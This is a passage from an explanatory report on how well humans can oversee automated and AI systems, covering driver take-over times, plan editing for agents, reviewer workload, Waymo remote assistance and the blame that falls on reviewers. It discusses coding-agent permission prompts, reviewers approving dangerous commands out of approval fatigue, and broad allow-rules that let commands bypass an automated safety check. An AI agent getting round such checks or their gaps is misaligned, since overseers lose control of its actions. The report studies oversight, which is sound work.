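Developers can limit the damage by choosing what happens when the overseer doesn't respond in time. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a motorway system that asks the driver to take over and stops the car if there is no response within 10 seconds. An unplanned stop has its own dangers but is much safer than carrying on. The payment agent could hold the money in the same way if nobody answers.

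### Getting back into the loop

People who supervise an automated process often struggle to take over when it fails, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task that people did with an expert system's help. When the system failed, slower decisions went together with low *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working on the task to passively watching it. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

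*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) likewise found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been doing the task for them. An intermediate level of automation might keep them involved, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the early evidence for this as mixed. An editable list of concepts or steps is one such intermediate level. It can keep overseers involved only if they use it regularly, and many people in the concept-editing studies never used the control.

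The best measurements of how quickly people can take back control come from self-driving cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a warning or a hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The 520 average times, taken from different experimental conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers were slow partly because they had no reason to hurry.

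A secondary task delayed takeover most when it occupied the driver's hands. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, a meta-analysis of such tasks, also found slower takeovers after activities that blocked the view of the road. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

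The averages make drivers look somewhat faster than they are because they leave out people who never reacted. Nearly all the studies also used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers recorded, so simulator times may not apply on the road.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take over. Experiments often allow 7 seconds, and the studies they compared recommended between 5 and 15. On average, the recommended time was 6 seconds longer than drivers took to make their first input, because a driver who has touched the brake still has to deal with the hazard. But a very early request can look like a false alarm, and the extra time doesn't help a driver who ignores it.

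Some drivers also take much longer than the average. In one experiment in the review, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to make their first input, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 5% of them would have needed more than 7 seconds. The situation wasn't urgent, so some of them could probably have reacted faster if necessary.

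A quick reaction doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation. The Department for Transport cites an experiment in which people watched videos of traffic and then reconstructed the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. In the department's own simulator study of 97 people, some took longer to take over than the 10-second limit, which nobody had told them about. Phone users often took control quickly but kept using their phones. Few participants checked their mirrors. An editing interface that records only how soon someone clicks would count quick but inattentive responses as successes.

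The experiments on editing suggest a similar range of times:

| What people did | Time |
|---|---|
| Labelled one concept of a bird | about 0.7 seconds |
| Made a first input after a takeover request | 2.7 seconds on average |
| Made 12 concept edits to one bird photograph (estimate) | about 8 seconds |
| Removed a wrong step from a short arithmetic solution | under 15 seconds |
| Watched traffic before reconstructing its layout | 7 to 20 seconds |
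| Resolved a silent defect in an agent's code | 10.8 minutes on average |

A person already studying the photograph could correct an error about a striped chest well within the 10 seconds the motorway system allows. But someone called back from another task would first have to work out what they were looking at, and might have to find the error without an alarm. A deadline of a few seconds would make the edit control useless for the code defects, so the code would have to wait for approval.

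### Judging first or seeing the model's answer first

When a decision can wait, the interface can also control what the overseer sees first. An overseer who reads that the chest is plain before looking at the photograph may *anchor* on that value, staying too close to it even when the evidence is against it. Asking for the overseer's judgment first, a form of cognitive forcing, prevents this but takes time. At 0.7 seconds per concept, judging the six sparrow concepts takes about 4 seconds. Judging all 112 concepts in the larger bird set takes 78 seconds per photograph, or about 126 hours for the whole test set. Making 12 edits per photograph takes 13.5 hours.

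One compromise is to hide only the values that could change the decision. In the sparrow model, the interface could use the weights to find each concept that would reverse the label if changed, ask for a judgment on those, and show the rest immediately. This would include concepts the model scored confidently but wrongly, but it would miss cases where the label changes only if two concepts are corrected together.

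Even this may take too long when a deadline is close, and rushing people creates its own problems. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, drivers made their first input after an average of 2.89 seconds when they had 7 seconds, and 2.10 seconds when they had 5. Zhang and colleagues list this experiment among several in which drivers with little time reacted fast but dangerously, for example by braking or steering hard. The car gave these drivers no suggestions, so the result doesn't show how time pressure changes the use of AI advice. A hurried reviewer might accept every value on the list, which would leave errors in place, or switch concepts on a hunch, which would spoil correct decisions. Developers should therefore test their interface at the speed people will use it.

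### Editing an agent's plan

By editing an agent's plan, people can correct mistakes before any action takes effect. *Plan-Then-Execute* tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit its plan before it started, and some could approve, correct or replace each action as it came up. Others could do both or neither. The agent always waited for participants to review any plan or action they could change, so the experiment tested how people approve an agent's work, not whether they can interrupt it in time.

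The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent's actions produced the right result.

| Task | Original plan's quality | Average after editing | Right result, fully automatic | Plan editing only | Action checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
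| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency task shows how an edit can come too late even without a deadline. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. Participants who checked every action but couldn't edit the plan all failed, because the plan had no step for the missing transaction and they could no longer add one. Plan editing made success possible, but only 10% to 13% of participants who could edit the plan got the right result.

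The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. Its plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan could not prevent this, but checking the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Across all tasks, about a third of the cases with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result.

Editing made all three of the originally good plans worse on average. The clearest harm was in the alarm task, where success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not check the actions. The study doesn't establish why, but participants deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added or split them, and may have removed details that the agent needed. Some participants asked for an undo button.

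Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, a much larger share than in the concept-editing studies. The bigger problem was that people had trouble telling which plans needed changing. Among participants who could not edit, only 3% to 21% distrusted each of the three flawed plans. One participant who could edit wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", although a couple had clearly needed work.

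*Plan-Then-Execute* concludes that involvement during execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning, but the evidence for a general benefit is weak. When plans were left unedited, checking the actions improved the result only for the trip to Japan. Success stayed at zero on the currency task and was slightly lower on the other four. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the overall averages. Both kinds of involvement also added to people's mental workload and lowered their confidence.

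The researchers suggest showing the action the agent would take beside each step of the plan, so people can see the effect of an edit before anything runs. They also suggest a trial run in simulation, after which users could revise the plan or the actions. A trial run could have revealed the wrong itinerary before the agent booked anything, if the simulation matched the real booking site.

Once an agent has started acting, correcting its plan may not be enough. If it has already bought tickets for the wrong day, changing the date in the plan affects the hotel it books next but not the tickets. The overseer also has to cancel the tickets, and the agent has to identify which of its finished steps are now wrong. Early edits therefore have more influence over the outcome, much as early changes to a model's reasoning have more effect than late ones.

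### An edit that has to last

In a sequence of related decisions, a correction to one may also have to apply to all the later ones. Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024) show this with aircraft engines in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their models use sensor readings from each flight to predict how many flights remain before an engine fails. The concepts are whether each of four components, such as the low-pressure turbine, has degraded.

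Editing works differently here than with a photograph, because nobody can see the state of a turbine by looking at sensor readings. Forest and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The model scores each component on every flight.
2. If a score rises above 0.5, an expert inspects that component.
3. If the inspection confirms the fault, the expert sets the concept to 1 for that flight and all later ones, since a worn part doesn't repair itself.
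4. The model recomputes the engine's remaining life.

Step 3 turns the correction into a *lasting edit*, which the system stores and applies to later cases. Without it, the model could go back to treating the turbine as healthy on the next flight, and someone would have to correct it again.

Forest and colleagues simulated these edits with the true component states. The table gives the root mean square error of the predictions in flights, so lower is better.

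| Model | Before edits | After edits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts only | 12.50 | 13.59 |
| Soft concepts only | 8.08 | 10.87 |
| Soft concepts plus unlabelled values | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| Concept embeddings | 6.15 | 5.96 |

Correct edits improved two of the models by about 4% or less and made the other two worse. The probable reason is that a fault is a yes-or-no fact, while an engine's remaining life falls with every flight. In the soft-concept model, the prediction is

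ŷ = b + w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + w₃ĉ₃ + w₄ĉ₄

If only the turbine, component 1, is faulty and the other scores stay near zero, fixing ĉ₁ at 1 holds the prediction at about b + w₁ for the rest of the engine's life, even as the true number of remaining flights falls. Before the edit, a gradually rising score could have carried some information about how worn the turbine was. The two models that improved also have values that can't be edited by name but still change with the sensor readings, so a lasting edit doesn't freeze their predictions.

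The procedure can correct only some errors. Setting a concept to 1 always lowers the predicted life, so the edit helps when the prediction is too high and makes the error worse when it is too low. An inspection happens only if the model gives a score above 0.5, so a fault that it misses stays hidden. In a separate test with two faulty components, the models mostly detected only the more serious fault. Forest and colleagues did not try the edits on those engines.

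If an inspector wrongly confirms a fault and the edit persists, the error affects every later prediction until someone removes it. A correct entry can also go out of date. When a workshop replaces the turbine, for example, the software should delete the stored value and return to the model's own score.

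## Workload and scale

An edit can also come too late because the overseer is busy with another case. When one person is responsible for more systems or decisions, this happens more often and that person sees a smaller share of the errors.

### How many systems one person can supervise

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to bring performance back up.

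fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a system can run alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, fan-out is 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. The person attends to the other three systems during the 9 minutes and returns to the first when it needs attention again.

Each system takes 3 minutes out of every 12, so four systems keep the person busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Three systems would take up 75% of the person's time, so a manager who kept to that limit would assign only two.

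Designers can raise fan-out by making systems need attention less often, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that this doesn't always help. A slower robot can go longer without attention but gets less done. A robot that follows elaborate instructions may take so long to instruct that the person gains nothing. An agent with a long, detailed plan has the same drawback, because someone has to check the plan.

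Real systems also don't wait their turn to need help. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, some of them have to wait while the person deals with others. In the simplest queueing model, with one person and no limit on the queue, the average wait is

wait = interaction time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is *utilisation*, the share of the time that the person is busy. With an average interaction time of 3 minutes, the waits are:

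| Utilisation | Average wait before anyone starts on a request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 70% | 7 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |

If the person is busy 90% of the time instead of 70%, they can handle 29% more requests, but each one waits almost four times as long. An edit that takes a few seconds can still miss a ten-minute deadline if it has to queue.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time in the fan-out formula. In the example, an average wait of 3 minutes would lower fan-out from 4 to 9 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 2.5. Waiting time includes the time before an operator notices that a vehicle needs help. In a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, waits reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems caused more of the delay than queues did. Capacity still fell by 36% when the aircraft were so automated that operators stepped in only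 for exceptions. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that their new model is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

Fan-out works best for systems that visibly get stuck. A classifier keeps running normally after a wrong answer, so its overseer has to search for errors among decisions that mostly need no attention.

### A day of 100,000 decisions

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers check a random 5%, spending three minutes on each. The reviews take 250 hours a day, which requires about 45 people if each spends 70% of an eight-hour shift reviewing.

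In the five-factor accounting, r is 0.05. Let n = 0.39, e = 0.8, p = 0.9 and t = 1, so that every edit comes in time. The number of errors corrected is then

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.39 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 ≈ 28

These figures are illustrative. Only n (0.39) comes from an experiment, and that experiment used a different task. It is the share of silent defects in a coding agent's work that programmers resolved. A few programmers noticed a defect but could not fix it, so 0.39 slightly understates the share they noticed.

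The reviewers also see 4,900 correct decisions. If they wrongly change 1% of these, they introduce 49 errors, and the day ends with 21 more errors than it would have without review. *Routing*, or sending reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong, changes this result. The table is based on the assumption that routing raises the error rate among reviewed cases to 20%.

| | Random 5% | Routed 5% | Everything |
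|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time | 250 hours | 250 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Errors among the reviewed decisions | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors corrected | 28 | 281 | 562 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 49 | 40 | 980 |
| Change in total errors | +21 | −241 | +418 |

Reviewing everything is the worst option, because random review already does more harm than good and reviewing everything multiplies that net harm by twenty. With these figures, review improves the system only if more than about 3.4% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. Hiring more reviewers can't fix this, but selecting cases that are more likely to be wrong or lowering the disruption rate can.

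Even if routing put all 2,000 errors in front of the reviewers, they would correct only 562 of them, or 28%. Routing would probably raise n, because reviewers miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. But routed cases are often hard, so reviewers might also wrongly change more than 1% of the correct decisions.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Reviewers of coding agents are in a similar position. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and a user can face dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

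According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 99% of the commands were safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

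The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic used the results to support a change to its own product, which gave it an interest in the outcome.

If n were 0.05 in the routed example above, the reviewers would correct 36 errors a day and make 40 correct decisions wrong. In practice, reviewers who approve almost everything would also make very few correct decisions wrong, but their review would take 250 hours a day and change almost no decisions.

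Anthropic has now made an automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. A classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only 6 more. The comparison used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the classifier would have blocked.

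People seem to review more carefully when the system asks them less often and about something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of these rejections must reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan, and most participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted flawed plans. Still, the rejection rate for plans shows that users are at least using the control.

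Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who opens three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. This matches the fan-out in the worked example, although the engineer arrived at it by habit rather than by measuring neglect time. When the agent's work affects other teams, the engineer goes back to reviewing each item.

### Answering a robotaxi's questions

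Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has remote assistance staff who answer questions from the cars rather than watch them. A car in an ambiguous situation sends a question, such as whether it may cross an intersection where the traffic lights are out. Answers take seconds on average, according to a Waymo letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The car stays in charge of the driving and can reject the advice, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone replies.

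Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. By the fan-out formula, if each answer took 30 seconds, a car could ask for one about every 21 minutes. Keeping staff below 70% utilisation would limit each car to about one request every half hour. The real load could be lighter, because the fleet includes parked cars, or heavier, because some of the 70 also deal with collisions and the police. Outsiders can't calculate it without knowing how often remote staff intervene, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose this.

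A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 led to delays when many Waymo cars requested confirmation at once. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first and wait until they get it. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 PM and that answers became slow. Some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary traffic caused some of these.

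The same cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. Waiting for an answer is cautious for one car, but much less so when hundreds of cars might do it on the same streets.

Queueing formulas usually assume that requests arrive independently, and a shared cause such as a power cut breaks that assumption. If 700 cars had each sent a question at once, 70 staff would have had ten questions each, and at 30 seconds per answer the last cars would have waited five minutes. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first rather than answer in order. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

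Quick answers can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus picking up children and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

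This was equivalent to a wrong edit to a single concept. As in a deferral model, the software chose the question, and the person's answer turned a correct stop into an illegal manoeuvre. The car could reject advice, but that didn't prevent the error. Such a safeguard works well when the sensors clearly detect something that conflicts with the advice, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is weaker when the car requested help because its software couldn't resolve the situation.

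### Choosing which cases people see

Waymo's cars, like many review systems, send questions to people based on uncertainty. In the routed example, 1,000 errors still never reach a reviewer, and many of them might be errors made with high confidence, which this method misses. Better training or a better edit control for reviewers would correct none of those 1,000 errors.

One remedy is to have reviewers check some of the cases that the routing passed over. Suppose they give 500 of their 5,000 daily reviews to a random sample of these cases. About 1.2% of the sample, or six cases, would be wrong, and reviewers would notice two of them. They would also correct 28 fewer errors among the routed cases. This would be a worse use of reviews if the only aim were to correct decisions, but after a month the reviewers would have found more than 60 errors that routing missed, perhaps enough to show that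 many share a cause.

Another option is to route cases by their resemblance to past mistakes. The memory that Steinmann and colleagues add to a concept bottleneck model can do this. It stores the network's internal encoding of cases the model got wrong, and flags a new case if its encoding is close enough to several of them. This could catch a confident error of a familiar kind, but not a new kind of error, because the memory would hold no similar cases.

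Routing also tends to ignore the state of the reviewer. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, object that the usual approach assumes the reviewer has the same capacity for every flagged case. They cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and judged 83% to be false. If those judgments are right, 17% of alerts are real, which is close to the 20% in the routed example, and analysts still learn to ignore whole classes of alert.

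Conklin and colleagues propose software for submarines, where one sailor may have to watch for intrusions into a network of nearly a thousand nodes while the crew avoids other ships. The software would estimate the sailor's workload from data such as depth and the number of vessels nearby. When the workload is high, it would hold back low-value alerts, unless the boat's outside connections made an attack more likely. Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could teach the sailor to approve whatever still gets through, so they require the software to save every case it handles alone for later audit and to send the sailor some cases for review regardless of risk. They have not yet tested whether the workload estimate predicts how well people review.

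### Letting software propose the edits

An AI assistant could go beyond routing and suggest the correction. It might compare the photograph with the concept list and propose switching on "striped chest", which the reviewer would accept or decline. This would save the reviewer from searching the list, but it would turn the work into a series of approval prompts.

Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 edits, of which 800 are correct and 200 are incorrect. A reviewer who approves 97% of proposals without looking closely lets through 776 correct edits and 194 incorrect ones. The review blocks six incorrect edits but also 24 correct ones, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the assistant. The reviewer improves the result only by rejecting incorrect proposals at a higher rate than correct ones.

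The choice of assistant matters for the same reason. An assistant trained on data similar to the model's may overlook the same errors. The language model that edited the invented robots' concepts had this weakness. An assistant with a different source of information, such as a second camera or the patient's earlier records, would be more useful even if it were no more accurate overall.

Proposals also make it easy to measure a reviewer's performance. The software can record how often a person declines good and bad proposals in a sample that experts have judged. If the two rates are about the same, the approval step isn't separating good proposals from bad ones, and the organisation could use the time for fewer, more thorough reviews.

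### Storing an edit for later cases

The remaining way to save human time is the lasting edit. Besides flagging likely mistakes, the memory in Steinmann and colleagues' system reuses corrections:

1. When someone edits a case, the software stores the edit together with the network's encoding of that case.
2. For each new case, it finds the stored encoding that is closest to the new one.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, it applies the stored edit. Otherwise, the model decides as usual.

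With a high threshold, the system reuses each edit more often but on less similar cases. The researchers choose the highest threshold at which reuse doesn't lower accuracy on labelled data. They tested the system on altered versions of the CUB bird photographs and on two tasks where the model decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. One digit task had very few training examples of the number 9, and the other used misleading colours. The last column shows results for the same model after further training on the cases that supplied the stored edits.

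| Task | Model alone | With stored edits | With further training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, few 9s | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The gains are moderate because the memory seldom reused an edit. On the bird photographs where it did, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Together with the overall gain, this implies that it reused edits on only about 5% of the photographs. The model had misclassified nearly all of these, so there were few correct decisions to spoil. Uncertainty-based routing would rarely find a group with such a high share of errors.

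The stored edits all came from true labels, as in other oracle experiments, but human edits would be less reliable. In the routed example, reviewers correct 281 decisions and spoil 40, so about one in eight of the edits that affect correctness is harmful. If the software reused each edit on 50 later cases, a single edit could correct or spoil 50 decisions that nobody reviewed. The proportions would be the same as before, but the damage would continue after the review ended. Even a correct edit can cause errors later if the software reuses it on a plain-chested bird whose encoding is close to that of a striped one.

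Storing an edit changes the reviewer's job from reviewing individual cases to making rules. A person who switches on "striped chest" for one bird needs to look at that bird, but storing the edit also requires someone to decide which future birds it should apply to, without seeing them. In Steinmann and colleagues' system, the threshold determines how widely each stored edit applies, so whoever sets it may influence more decisions than the people who make the edits.

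Waymo's response to the power cut was a rule of this kind. Staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions about dark signals. One entry replaces many separate answers, but staff have to mark the right area and remove the entry when the power returns. Suppressing a concept in all of a model's output, as Steerling-8B allows, is also a rule rather than a correction to one answer.

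Many users of coding agents make rules without thinking of them as rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow almost anything, for instance by permitting every Python program. Such a rule saves a lot of time for a user who is tired of approving safe commands, but it also allows the rare dangerous command that a prompt might have stopped. Anthropic suspends the broadest of these rules while its automated check is on, because they would let commands bypass the check.

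A developer can also build the correction into the network. Xiong, Dong and colleagues do this in *Intervening in Black Box* for image classifiers that have no concept layer. Their software finds categories that the network often confuses and fits a small concept model that imitates the network on them. It calculates how much each concept contributes to the errors and removes those that contribute most. It then trains the original network to match the edited model on the confused categories while keeping its old answers elsewhere.

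The largest gain was 2.64 percentage points, on small everyday images. On bird photographs, the gains were between 0.26 and 0.65 points. These are net figures, so they don't show how many right answers became wrong. No person chose the concepts, although someone could inspect the list before the network learns from it. Changes would be harder to reverse after that, because a stored edit can be deleted individually, but undoing a change to the network means restoring an older copy and losing whatever else the network has learned since.

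Rules have one advantage over single edits because people can test them before they take effect. The software can run a proposed rule on last month's cases and list every decision it would have changed. If there are 300, a reviewer could check a random 50 in two and a half hours, at three minutes each. This is a better use of the time than 50 ordinary reviews because the rule changes the decision in every sampled case. The test can't cover conditions that didn't occur last month, so a rule also needs an expiry date and a record of the decisions it changes.

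## Trust, blame and legal duties when an edit control exists

An edit control can change how willing people are to use a system and who is blamed when it fails, even if it corrects few errors. It can also help an organisation claim that a human oversees its decisions. Organisations may therefore install one for reasons that have little to do with correcting errors.

### People prefer models they can adjust

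Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts.

Participants forecast 20 high school students' percentiles on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made the same forecasts, and participants knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more for accurate forecasts and had to decide in advance whether to use the model or only their own judgment. The researchers randomly varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

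| Allowed changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory study | Chose the model, online study | Average change, online study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% | 5.00 |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | – | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | – | 68% | 1.33 |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | – | – |

The model was almost as popular when people could adjust its output by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by up to 10. Yet a 2-percentile change can reduce the average error of 17.5 by at most 2 points, or about 11%. People wanted some control but seemed to care little about how much it could achieve.

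Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts. A third experiment, with 818 people online, helps explain why. In its second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who used only their own judgment and 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. It was 17.9 for those who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles and 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely. Combining these errors with the choices in the laboratory study gives a rough estimate of the benefit:

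model not adjustable: 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 ≈ 22.5

model adjustable by up to 10: 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 ≈ 19.5

If the same 76% had used the model without changing anything, the average error would have been 19.7, so nearly all of the improvement comes from more people using the model rather than from their adjustments. People chose their own method in that round, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the first round, when the researchers assigned the method at random, unrestricted adjustments made the forecasts significantly less accurate than the model's own, and limited adjustments did not improve them.

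Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people often made the forecasts worse, but argue that this may be acceptable if people make fewer errors overall. That is a good argument when people would otherwise ignore a better model, but it doesn't apply to an overseer whose employer already runs the model on every case, because an edit control can't increase the model's use there.

The control may also have made people trust the model more. Of those who could adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. People without the control had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not learned how inaccurate their judgment was. This may explain part of the difference. In the concept-editing studies, having the control barely affected how much people said they trusted the model. If such controls do raise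 trust in other settings, overseers may check the model less.

### Controls that do nothing

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found in *The illusion of control* (2018) that a control can please people even if it doesn't work. They gave people a slider that was supposed to set how popular the posts in a Twitter feed would be. People with a slider were more satisfied with their feed, even when the slider only shuffled the posts. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often held themselves responsible.

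The original effect was about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 762 adults from a random sample of the US population and estimated an increase of only 0.13 points. Of the 226 people who had the fake slider, 64 used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, but having it on the screen had no clear effect. Follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users, which copied more of the original design, also found a small effect.

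The illusion therefore seems real but weak, at least for people who browse a feed for a minute with nothing at stake. People also can't easily tell whether a feed has become "more popular". An edit control that recomputes the label immediately is easier to check, because the user sees whether anything changed. A reviewer whose corrections go to another department for a final decision gets no such feedback and could keep making useless edits for months.

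### Responsibility without influence

An overseer blamed for a system's failure can lose a job or face a lawsuit, while people who blame themselves for a broken slider lose very little. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises Elish's idea as the reverse, in which the nearest human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility. This can be accidental or intentional.

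Such blame could build up in the system with 100,000 decisions a day. Even with routing, its 45 reviewers approve 719 wrong decisions a day that take effect, or about 16 each. After a serious mistake, an investigator could easily find out who approved the decision and that this person had a working edit control. It would take much more work to find out that the employer allowed three minutes per case, or that most reviewers would have missed the same error. Similarly, the Waymo staff member who answered "No" about the school bus is easier to identify than all the people who decided the car should ask a yes-or-no question.

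A reviewer who had the time, evidence and authority to correct a decision, but approved it without looking, deserves some of the blame. An investigator has to establish what the reviewer could realistically have noticed and changed, because the existence of an edit control doesn't show that they could have done either.

Organisations can reduce the problem by dividing responsibility. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, developers might watch for a gradual decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the developers to retrain the model. When the same error keeps returning, responsibility moves to people who can change the system.

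Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies assume, without testing, that they can. Green argues that the policies can also do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the results. In an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green warns policymakers against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote.

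Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification for public approval. Policy has not moved far in this direction. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as becoming the default safeguard in US government.

Experiments on vigilance and automation bias support Green's claim about what people can do. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can know whether an agency would have dropped its algorithm if it couldn't have promised human review. Advance approval can't correct a later error in one person's case, so it works better as an addition to human review than as a replacement.

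### Reasons to keep the control

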